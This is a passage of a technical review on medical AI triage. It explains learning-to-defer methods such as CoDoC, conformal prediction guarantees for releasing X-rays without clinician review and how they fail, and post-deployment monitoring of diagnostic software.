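The limit also rises when clinicians miss more findings, because human review then helps patients less and is less often justified. If clinicians overlook half of the faint findings that the tool scores low, the limit for those films is 1%. This result is less comfortable because the patients' own risk has not fallen, and a hospital might reasonably respond by finding a better reader.

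### Comparing the software with the clinician

Clinicians don't miss all findings equally often, so a single miss rate for every film is crude. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate, from past cases, who is more likely to be right about the case at hand. Mozannar and Sontag's version trains two functions. One gives an answer h(x) for a film x, and the other, d(x), equals 1 if the film should go to a clinician and 0 if not. If y is the truth and a is the clinician's answer, the loss for one film is:

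loss = (1 − d(x)) × [h(x) is not y] + d(x) × [a is not y]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is 1 whenever the person or program that settled the case got it wrong. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the average loss is lowest under the rule that defers whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the software to read the film correctly.

A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for how likely the clinician is to be right. Suppose the software's confidence is 90% on one film and 70% on another. A clinician would be right 97% of the time on films like the first and 60% of the time on films like the second. A rule that defers below 80% confidence keeps the first film and sends the second to the clinician, and both choices are wrong. Clinicians may also have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's notes, so they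 can be the better judge even when the software's confidence is high.

This loss is too hard to minimize directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For an X-ray, the software divides a total of 1 between "finding", "no finding" and "defer", and training minimizes:

−log(share of the right answer) − [clinician was right] × log(share of "defer")

If the clinician got a training film wrong, the second term disappears and training rewards the software only for answering correctly. If the clinician was right, training also rewards it for deferring. Let q be the clinician's chance of being right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the share of "defer" settles at q / (1 + q), and the share of each answer settles at its probability divided by 1 + q. For a film that is 95% likely to be normal, read by a clinician who would be right 90% of the time, the shares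 are 0.50 for "no finding", 0.03 for "finding" and 0.47 for "defer". The software picks "no finding", the largest share, and keeps the film, as the optimal rule requires.

Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets a limited model specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model is limited to linear boundaries. A model trained alone has to accommodate both groups and fits neither. Joint training lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiments used simulated experts.

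Hospitals usually buy a finished product and can't retrain it. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a deferral rule for a model that is already fixed. They write Chow's rule in a form that covers the rules discussed so far: defer if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking. If the penalty is M for a miss and R for asking, this gives the clinical threshold above. If the penalty is 1 for every error and 0 for asking, it gives Mozannar and Sontag's comparison.

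### CoDoC

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and the final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC is a small program that runs on top of an existing diagnostic product. Its only input is the product's confidence score, not the image, and its output is either "use the product's answer" or "defer".

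CoDoC learns the rule from past cases for which the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, are known. The developers first fix the score above which the product calls a case suspicious. They then estimate how the scores are distributed among the cancers that clinicians caught, the cancers they missed, the healthy women they cleared and the healthy women they recalled. From these four distributions, they calculate how much better or worse the clinician does than the product at each score. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity in that calculation. CoDoC defers to the clinician at every score where the clinician does better.

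The curves have to be smooth because cancers are rare. With only a few dozen of them, many pairs of cut-offs perform equally well on past cases, leaving no good reason to choose one over another. Smoothing fills the gaps between cases and produces a single pair. Dvijotham and colleagues found that their method did better than a plain search for the best cut-offs on a small dataset, but that there was almost no difference on large ones.

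The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. The centres normally use double reading, with a third opinion if needed. The researchers fitted the deferral rule on 12,169 other cases, including 243 cancers, and used about 48,600 more to choose between versions. They report 25% fewer false positives than double reading at an equivalent detection rate, and 66% less work for clinicians. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, which implies that the software settled about two-thirds of the cases alone.

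The preprint's detailed figures are a little less impressive than the headline. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which cut false positives by about 21%. Sensitivity was 68.3% with CoDoC and 67.6% without. Dvijotham and colleagues also claim better accuracy than double reading when CoDoC defers to one reader, who sees only 15% of the cases. Specificity was higher in that version, at 96.5%, but sensitivity was only 64.4%.

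On a set of 7,074 examinations from New York, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the radiologists' reading, with sensitivity unchanged at 96.7%. The set contained only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means one was missed. It also counted only cancers confirmed by biopsy within 120 days. Cancers the radiologist overlooked would seldom have been biopsied that soon, so the radiologists probably looked better than they were.

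The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half of them for fitting the rule. Five commercial products and a group of radiologists had judged who needed a sputum test. For three of the products, CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% at the same sensitivity, but required one human reading for every three or four people. It did not help the other two, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. To see whether a more complex rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted them to the test cases themselves, which normally inflates the results. Even this gave almost no improvement. Deferral improves accuracy only if clinicians tend to be right where the software is wrong, and a hospital can check this on old cases before buying a product.

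All these results come from past cases, in which clinicians read every film as part of their ordinary work, not just difficult ones selected by software. CoDoC also automates both positive and negative answers, so a woman with a very high score is recalled without a clinician's review. The X-ray tool in the running example never does this, and under Jia and colleagues' criticality factor such a case would go to a clinician. Google funded the research, and most of the researchers worked there.

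*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) compares several methods on Collab-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with human expert readings. Methods that add deferral to a finished model, as CoDoC does, performed worse than a new method that can show the clinician the software's opinion when it hands over a case. The new method's accuracy was above a baseline of 92.3% per finding. The paper claims to be the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images with human expert readings, but CoDoC had already used recorded readings, so the claim depends on a narrow definition of the field. Collab-CXR is also only moderately large.

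### Where the rules fail

The cost-based threshold treats the score as a true probability. If a film scores 0.5% but films like it show a finding 2% of the time, the tool releases it at an expected loss equivalent to 4 readings, compared with 1.4 if a person had read it. CoDoC is less exposed to this error because it is fitted to past outcomes at each score, so it can correct for a product's overconfidence as long as that overconfidence stays the same. Conformal methods also set their cut-off from past cases, and add a statistical guarantee. But neither CoDoC nor conformal methods protect against a change in what a score means. With the new detectors, the faint collapsed lungs scored 0.5%, low enough to be released even under the stricter limit of 0.56%.

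Unfamiliar films cause a similar problem. A score of 0.3% might belong to an ordinary normal film or to a type of image absent from the tool's training data, and a rule based only on the score treats them alike. Dvijotham and colleagues tested their mammography product, which they had trained on British and American data, on women at an American community screening centre that had supplied none of that data. The product was noticeably less accurate there. CoDoC still raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points compared with the radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2) and cut readings by 55%, but the researchers had refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers. A hospital that installs the old rule unchanged can't count on the same result. A separate check on the input, like the quality check in the colon-biopsy workflow, is safer.

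Rules that count every error equally can fail even when the probabilities are right. If a film has a 5% chance of a finding, software that calls it normal is right 95% of the time. A clinician who misses 10% of findings and raises false alarms on 5% of normal films would be right 94.75% of the time. Under Mozannar and Sontag's basic rule, the software therefore keeps the film. With the values used above, the expected loss is equivalent to 10 readings if the software releases the film and about 2.5 if it sends the film to the clinician.

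This fault comes from the simplest loss function, and both methods allow a better one. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula accepts any loss values, and CoDoC has a setting that trades sensitivity against specificity, but that setting is the same for every case. If missing a collapsed lung is ten times as bad as missing a typical finding, the limit for a collapsed lung should be about 0.056%, so the tool would need a separate score for each serious condition.

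### Clinicians whose accuracy changes

A clinician's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A deferral rule fitted to their average performance would rely on them too little in the early morning and too much later in the morning.

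This method makes the same comparison as Mozannar and Sontag's, except that the clinician's chance of being correct depends on the time. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each time slot. The other uses a recurrent network, which processes cases in sequence, and also takes into account whether the clinician's recent answers were correct.

Mou and colleagues tested both the separate rules and the network on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. They compared them with ordinary learning to defer, which was trained separately for each weekday but did not account for the time of day. The score for each case came from the software, or from the expert if the software deferred. In a simulation of general radiology, the average AUC over 14 findings rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with separate rules and 0.836 with the network. In a simulation of emergency work, it rose from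 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively. The gains were largest where the software was weak, such as for an enlarged central chest, where AUC rose from 0.680 to 0.767 in the general simulation.

The experiment used a simulated expert rather than a radiologist. The researchers took the pattern of decline from a study of tired trainees, fitted it to the accuracy range of real CheXpert readers, and then exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The experiment shows that a rule can exploit fatigue that is strong and regular, but it provides little evidence of how large the gain would be in a real department. The simulated expert was also equally likely to err on easy and difficult films, which is probably not true of tired people.

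A separate experiment with everyday photographs used the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from knowing when people usually get worse, which a hospital could put into a timetable without recording every doctor's mistakes. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of mistakes to monitor staff.

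Giving the software more cases when clinicians are tired creates a further problem. In the cost formula, raising the human miss rate from 10% to 30% raises the limit from 0.56% to 0.71%, so the tool would release more films just when staff are least able to notice that it has gone wrong. For a routine outpatient film, the hospital would do better to wait until the next morning, an option these models leave out.

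Staff rotas also complicate deferral, because the available clinicians change from case to case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this setting that learns only whether the option it chose was correct. Under certain mathematical assumptions, its average loss over a long series of cases approaches that of the best fixed rule within the class it can learn. To achieve this, it must occasionally choose at random among all its options, including the possible diagnoses. No hospital could accept a randomly chosen diagnosis, so the only safe way to experiment would be to send a few extra cases to clinicians. The algorithm also needs to find out promptly whether each of its own answers was right, and the X-ray hospital doesn't know this about its released films.

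### Which patients lose support when software abstains

When software only advises, it abstains by staying silent, and the clinician decides without it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this in two emergency departments, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and at the Boston hospital that supplied the public MIMIC-IV-ED dataset. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The researchers tested three versions of an auditor, a separate program that hid predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain.

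The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but their reactions to the software were simulated. The simulated clinicians changed their decisions only when the model predicted something worse than they had expected. They always accepted these worse predictions for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted one in five. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with the range across the three auditors in the last column.

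| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage, the model was better than the clinicians, and hiding predictions lost at least half of the improvement. At discharge, the clinicians were better, and hiding predictions undid most of the damage caused by the model's advice. The combination beat the clinicians only at Vanderbilt, and only slightly. This kind of auditor mainly protects clinicians from a model that is worse than they are, and a hospital that knows this about its model could also switch it off.

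Brown and colleagues were concerned that the auditor might silence the software mostly for certain groups. They compared white patients with other patients, under-50s with older patients, and men with everyone else. For each pair, they averaged the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, then added the three averages. In most comparisons using the realistic models, hiding predictions was fairer than showing them all, and they conclude that their concern did not materialize. But a sum over race, age and sex can't show which groups gained and which lost, and the main results don't include the share of predictions hidden in each group. The simulation's design suggests that hiding a correct warning harms elderly and chronically ill patients most, because the simulated clinicians always follow warnings about them.

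In the CoDoC study, the system deferred to clinicians more often for some groups, including women over 70. The AI that read the mammograms had significantly lower specificity than the human reader for these women. CoDoC had no information about age and detected the difference from the AI's scores alone. The women benefited from having more of their cases deferred, although CoDoC's specificity for them was still lower than the reader's.

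Patients are at greatest risk when the software should defer their case to a clinician and doesn't. Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and found differences in sensitivity between patient groups in every collection and for every diagnosis. Requiring higher confidence doesn't necessarily narrow these differences. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstention raised average accuracy but often helped the groups for which accuracy was already high. In some of the worst-served groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell as the model abstained more, because its confidence was highest on cases it got wrong.

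Suppose a model has learned to recognize a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. An untreated patient has no drain, so the model classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold sends the less certain X-rays to a clinician, but not this one.

The overall event-release rate can hide the problem. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly findings are in patients from one minority, and the tool releases 3 of those and 7 of the other 900. The overall rate is 1%, but it is 3% for the minority and 0.8% for everyone else. The hospital can calculate the rates separately and set a lower threshold for the group, though with only three missed findings a month, it will need a long time to be sure of the difference. It may do better to ask for a model whose accuracy is more similar across groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities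 Across Groups*, models with similar accuracy across groups before any abstention also had smaller gaps after it.

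## Limiting missed cases among those released without review

A threshold chosen from costs or past accuracy does not limit how many findings the tool will miss in the films it releases next month. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds using cases with known answers, provides such a limit even if the tool's scores are not true probabilities. However, the usual guarantee limits all types of error combined, while a hospital that releases films without review is mainly worried about missed findings.

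### How conformal prediction works

Angelopoulos and Bates explain the most common version, split conformal prediction, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The hospital starts with *calibration cases*, films that were not used to train the tool and for which the hospital knows the right answer. For each film, it computes a *conformal score*, which is 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the right answer. If a film shows a finding and the tool put the probability of a finding at 80%, the score is 0.2. If the tool put it at 5%, the score is 0.95, so a high score means a bad mistake.

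The hospital then chooses an error level, α, and sorts the conformal scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is a *quantile*, a value that a chosen share of the scores do not exceed. With n calibration cases, it is the conformal score in position:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 films and α at 10%, k is 900, so the cut-off is the 900th lowest score.

For a new film, the software calculates a conformal score for each of the two possible answers and keeps any answer that scores at or below the cut-off. The answers it keeps form the *prediction set*. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and the tool gives a film a 3% probability of a finding. "No finding" scores 0.03 and "finding" scores 0.97, so the set contains only "no finding". If the probability is 50%, both answers score 0.5 and the set contains both. With a cut-off of 0.3, the set for that 50% film would be empty.

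The set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, a property called *marginal coverage*. This holds because, if the new film comes from the same population as the 999 calibration films, its conformal score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, although the sets would be useless.

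### Which sets allow a release

*Conformal triage* turns each prediction set into an action. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, use this scheme:

| Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|
| Only "no event" | Release |
| Only "event" | Flag as urgent |
| Both answers | Defer to a clinician |
| Empty | Defer to a clinician |

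Other schemes are more permissive. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, accept the software's answer whenever the set contains a single label. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of models that analyse maps of brain connections, also proposes automatic triage for any single-label set. When there are only two possible labels, such a rule would let software decide positive cases as well as negative ones, as CoDoC does.

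Empty sets are harder to interpret. The review treats an empty set as a sign of an unusual scan, which should go to an expert. Bary and colleagues do the same under one way of computing conformal scores, but under two others they treat an empty set as a sign of extreme confidence and accept the software's answer. A hospital that did this with the first kind of score would accept the software's answer on the most ambiguous cases. Deferring every case with an empty set avoids this mistake.

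### Why an overall guarantee can fail every ill patient

In the running example, an α of 10% allows the tool to produce 1,000 wrong sets among 10,000 films a month. The films contain 1,000 findings, so the tool could release all 1,000 findings without review and still meet the guarantee.

The general limit follows in two steps. Let π be the prevalence of the event, and let *event coverage* be the share of events whose prediction set includes "event". In the best case for overall coverage, the sets are right for everyone without the event, so:

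1 − α ≤ π × event coverage + (1 − π)

event coverage ≥ 1 − α/π

If α is larger than π, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The event-release rate can therefore be as high as α/π or 100%, whichever is smaller.

| Error level α | Guaranteed event coverage at 10% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |

A very bad tool can reach the worst case. Suppose it puts the probability of a finding below 20% on every film, and 900 of the 999 calibration films are normal. The normal films then have conformal scores below 0.2, and the films with findings have scores above 0.8. The cutoff is the 900th lowest score, which belongs to a normal film, so "finding" never enters a prediction set and the tool releases nearly every film. Its sets still contain the correct label about 90% of the time, as the guarantee requires.

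Some methods instead limit the error rate within the released group. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, sort head CT scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups without constructing prediction sets. They choose the cut-offs so that, with high probability, at least a set share of the low-risk group is truly negative. Setting that share at 95%, for example, limits the released-group event rate to 5%. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* similarly controls the error rate among the patients its software selects for action.

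This is more useful than overall coverage, but it doesn't limit the event-release rate. If 5% of the 4,000 released X-rays showed a finding, the tool would release 200 X-rays with findings a month, a fifth of all X-rays with findings.

The head CT study also shows that the guarantee depends on accurate labels. The researchers calibrated the method on 3,000 scans with labels extracted from radiology reports, and it met its targets on other scans from that collection. But it missed the target for the low-risk group on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to abnormalities that the routine reports had missed, which made the calibration cases look healthier than they were.

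### Calibration by class and its price

Calibration by class sets a separate cut-off for each answer. The hospital sets the cut-off for including "finding" in a set using only calibration films that show a finding. The guarantee then applies separately to films with findings, so α limits the event-release rate directly, whatever the prevalence.

With α at 1% and 99 confirmed findings, the position k is 99, so the finding to which the tool gave the lowest probability sets the cut-off. The tool may release only films that it rates lower than that finding. A new finding is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so it has a 1% chance of falling below them all.

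With 98 findings, that chance would be 1 in 99, slightly more than 1%, and even the lowest-rated finding would not give a strict enough cut-off. The method then puts "finding" in every set, and the tool can release nothing. In general, no release is possible if the calibration set contains this many events or fewer:

⌈1/α⌉ − 2

The brackets mean rounding up. The hospital needs at least 9 events at an α of 10% and at least 99 at an α of 1%. With 10% prevalence, 990 labelled X-rays contain 99 findings on average, but the number varies, so the hospital would need about 1,120 X-rays to have a 90% chance of getting at least 99 findings.

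The X-ray hospital could collect that many in three or four days. It would take longer if the hospital wanted a separate guarantee for each serious condition. If 20 of the 1,000 monthly findings were collapsed lungs, collecting 99 of them would take five months.

Reaching the minimum does not make the limit reliable, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a class with 10 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%, where the true coverage has a 10.7% chance of being below 80%. For the X-ray hospital with 99 findings, the formula behind that figure gives a 37% chance that the true event-release rate is above 1%, and a 13.5% chance that it is above 2%. With 1,000 findings, the chance of exceeding 2% falls to about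 0.5%.

With those 1,000 findings, the threshold would also be set at the tenth-lowest score. In the running example, ten findings score below the current threshold of 1%, so calibration by class would leave the threshold almost unchanged and clinicians would still read about 60% of the films. When a tool is accurate and has plenty of confirmed events, the extra protection adds very little to clinicians' reading.

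A hospital could also keep a single cut-off and lower α to 0.1%, which guarantees the same 99% event coverage at 10% prevalence. This takes at least 999 labelled films, about as many as before. But with exactly 999, the tool's largest error on any film, normal or abnormal, sets the cut-off. For example, if the tool had given one normal film a 99.9% probability of a finding, it could release only films rated below 0.1%.

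### The lung-cancer audit

Li and colleagues tested what happens when events are scarce and the tool is weaker. They used two public collections of patients with non-small-cell lung cancer and counted death within two years as the event. They took models developed on one collection of 420 patients, of whom 59.8% had died, and applied them to the other. From the 211 patients in the second collection, they excluded 67 with incomplete data and 21 whose follow-up ended too early, which left 123 patients and 28 deaths (22.8%).

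A model trained on the first collection tends to overestimate risk in the second, so the researchers added a prevalence correction. It lowers every patient's predicted risk by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average matches the observed death rate and the patients' ranking by risk stays the same. The researchers randomly split the 123 patients 200 times. In each split, they used 31 patients to fit the correction, another 31 to set the conformal cut-offs and the remaining 61 to test the result.

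The table shows the averages at an α of 10%, for one model based on clinical data and another based on measurements from scans.

| Model | Calibration | Human-review rate | Event-release rate | Released-group event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | One cut-off, no correction | 100% | 0% | No releases |
| Clinical | One cut-off, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Clinical | By class | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
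| Imaging | One cut-off, no correction | 47.8% | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| Imaging | One cut-off, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
| Imaging | By class | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

For the clinical model, the correction cut the review rate by more than half, but the software released 39% of the patients who died without review. In the worst 5% of splits, it released at least 77% of them. Marginal coverage fell only from 0.917 to 0.910, so a hospital that checked only coverage and workload would have considered the correction a success.

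The correction barely changed coverage, but it replaced unnecessary reviews with missed deaths. Before the correction, about 8% of the sets were wrong, all for patients who survived, and those patients went to a clinician anyway. Afterward, 9% were wrong, and released deaths accounted for nearly all of these (39% of 22.8% is 8.9%).

Li and colleagues use the imaging model as a comparison in which the correction made no difference. Its results are arguably more worrying, because a single cut-off released 41% of the patients who died even without a correction. The software released about 52% of all patients, so it was not much better than random selection at keeping patients who died from being released. The audit also tried a conformal method designed for changes in prevalence. The method sent every patient to review when used with the clinical model, but released 84.5% of those who died when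 used with the imaging model.

Calibration by class prevented most of these releases by sending nearly everyone to a clinician. The 31 calibration patients included about seven deaths on average, and the method needs at least nine at this α. In 76.6% of possible splits, the calibration set has too few deaths, so the software can't release anyone. Li and colleagues therefore treat the high review rate as a sign that the data can't support release, not as successful automation.

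The shortage of deaths in the calibration group is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers enlarged the group to 61 patients, the chance of having too few deaths fell to 1%, but the clinical model still sent 85.1% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died. Its AUC on these patients was only 0.689. Including more deaths in the calibration group would allow a less cautious cut-off, but it would not help the model distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

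Li and colleagues caution that all 200 splits reuse the same 123 patients, so the splits show how much the outcome depends on how the data are divided but are not independent validation. The patients are a convenience sample with complete records, and the analysis doesn't model incomplete follow-up. The researchers expect the percentages to differ for other models and hospitals, and they say the results do not support unattended use.

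### Two tests under changed conditions

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal methods to medical summaries written by a language model. A second model scores each sentence. CARE then highlights statements in the summary that the source may not support, and passages in the source that the summary may have wrongly omitted. An unhighlighted error resembles a finding released without review, because nothing prompts the clinician to check it. The researchers aimed to keep two rates below 15%: the share of summaries with an unhighlighted false statement, and the average share of omissions left unhighlighted.

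On documents like those used for calibration, CARE met both targets on average in all five collections. The researchers then set the omission thresholds on one collection and used them unchanged on each of the others. The omission rate was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 combinations and 15.5% in the other. The formal guarantee did not apply to any of these transfers. The thresholds transferred well largely because they were stricter than necessary, producing omission rates of only 2.1% to 10.3% on the collections used to set them.

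A change in document length was a bigger problem. When the researchers calibrated on short discharge summaries from one collection and tested on long ones, 17.5% of the summaries had an unhighlighted false statement, compared with 12.7% when they mixed the lengths. A long document has more chances for error, so a hospital that began admitting patients with longer records could exceed its limit even if the software was no worse at judging each sentence.

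CARE's guarantee for omissions must hold with 95% confidence, which is stricter than holding on average over calibration sets. It requires at least 19 calibration documents, because 19 is the smallest n for which 0.85^n is below 0.05. For the X-ray hospital, with its limit of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 confirmed findings instead of 99, and the tool must release none of them.

As with the head CT scans, the guarantee depends on how accurate the labels are, and a language model produced most of CARE's labels. When two clinicians relabelled a small sample of summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the omission rate was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

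In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) tested a more drastic change. Vision-language models match images with written descriptions, here of skin diseases. The researchers calibrated on one collection of skin images and tested on two from other sources. On the first test collection, an existing conformal method applied to one model produced sets of diagnoses that included the right one for 96.4% of images overall, but only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous.

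Their method, CALCoDe, identifies diagnoses that the sets often leave out or that have too few examples to judge, and uses separate calibration images to give each one a more lenient cut-off. It also defers images that look too unfamiliar. For actinic keratosis, this raised coverage from 77.0% to 97.0% among the images it did not defer. In tests of four models on both new collections, only CALCoDe had coverage of at least 95% every time, both overall and for the worst-covered diagnosis.

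The sets became almost useless for narrowing down a diagnosis. On the first collection, they averaged 6.71 of the seven possible diagnoses, and CALCoDe deferred another 13.2% of images. On the second, made up of ordinary clinical photographs, they averaged 4.99 of five diagnoses, and CALCoDe deferred 32.1% of images. A set that lists nearly every disease can't justify releasing a patient. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that calibration can't recover distinctions that the underlying model doesn't make. They also say that their guarantee holds only if new images of a disease resemble the calibration images of that disease, so it did not ensure the high coverage they observed on the new collections.

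### When each guarantee expires

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the new case is drawn from the same population as the calibration cases. Statisticians call such cases *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantees differ in which part of the population has to stay the same.

| Guarantee | What must stay the same | Prevalence rises, findings look the same | New detectors change the images |
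|---|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | The whole mix of cases | Can fail | Can fail |
| Quality of the released group | The whole mix of cases | Can fail | Can fail |
| Coverage by class | How the tool scores true findings | Holds | Can fail |

Suppose prevalence at the X-ray hospital rises from 10% to 15% one winter, while the kinds of findings stay the same. The tool still releases 1% of X-rays with findings, so the event-release rate stays within its limit, but the number of missed cases rises from 10 a month to 15. The released-group event rate rises from 0.25% to about 0.4%, which would exceed a limit of 0.3%.

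The new detectors in the earlier example also break the class-specific guarantee, because they lowered the scores of some true findings. The calibration films came from the old detectors, so the cut-off was right for images the hospital no longer takes. The hospital needs separate monitoring to notice when its patients or images change.

Once it has noticed, it can recalibrate, but using the most easily available new cases would make the tool less safe. Clinicians confirm findings only on the films they read, and the tool has already removed the lowest-scoring films. If the hospital in the original example recalibrated on the 990 findings its clinicians saw in a month, an α of 1% would set the new cut-off at the ninth-lowest score among them. The tool would then release 18 findings a month instead of 10, and each further recalibration would add about eight more. To avoid this, clinicians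 have to read a random selection of all films, including those the tool would have released.

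## Monitoring statistics and how quickly they detect harm

Few hospitals are equipped to notice such a change. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after installation. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) write in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* that most customers for commercial medical AI can't measure its performance or drift themselves and have to rely on the vendor.

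The statistics a hospital could use fall into three classes, according to the evidence they need.

| Evidence needed | Examples | What the statistic misses |
|---|---|---|
| The software's inputs and outputs | Image contrast, distribution of scores, release rate | Whether a change does any harm |
| Clinicians' reactions | Override rate, disagreement with the radiologist's report | Errors in cases that no clinician sees |
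| Confirmed outcomes | Calibration, event-release rate, released-group event rate | Recent harm, because answers arrive late and in small numbers |

### Statistics that need no true answers

The hospital knows every film's contrast, score and release decision as soon as the tool has processed it, so it can compare this month's films with those of a reference month with almost no extra work. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK's medical device regulator. It lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as one measure. For every possible score, the test compares the share of films at or below that score in the two months, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

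In the running example, the new detectors lowered the scores of 30 findings a month from about 5% to 0.5%. Among 10,000 films, this creates a gap of at most 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.9 points in one comparison out of 20, so the test would almost certainly miss the change. The same test applied to image contrast would probably raise an alarm within days, because the new detectors altered every film. But it would do so even if the new contrast didn't affect the tool's accuracy.

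Input and output statistics are most useful when a fault affects a large share of cases. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to a mammography scanner that tripled the recall rate, although nobody had changed the AI model. Monitoring the release rate or recall rate detects that kind of fault quickly, but it can't detect *concept drift*, in which the correct output for the same input changes. For example, if a new guideline lowers the size at which lung nodules need action, the films and scores stay the same, but some of the released films now count as missed findings.

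Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. If M is a measure of performance, such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate, the second test looks for evidence that:

M before − M after > τ

This test needs true answers from both periods.

### The Stanford monitoring method

A group at Stanford University has tried to judge an AI product's individual answers without knowing the correct ones. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) presents the method to policymakers, and *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind it. The researchers trained five models of different designs to detect bleeding in the brain on head CT scans. Each model reads the same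 scan as the product being monitored, and the share that agree with the product is used to measure confidence in its answer. The method needs no access to the product's internal workings, which vendors usually keep closed.

The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans with a product that the FDA had cleared.

| Agreement of the five models with the product | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
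| All five agree | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed with the product in 454 of its 592 errors (77%). In the other 138, all six programs gave the same wrong answer, usually because the bleed was extremely subtle or because something else on the scan looked like a bleed.

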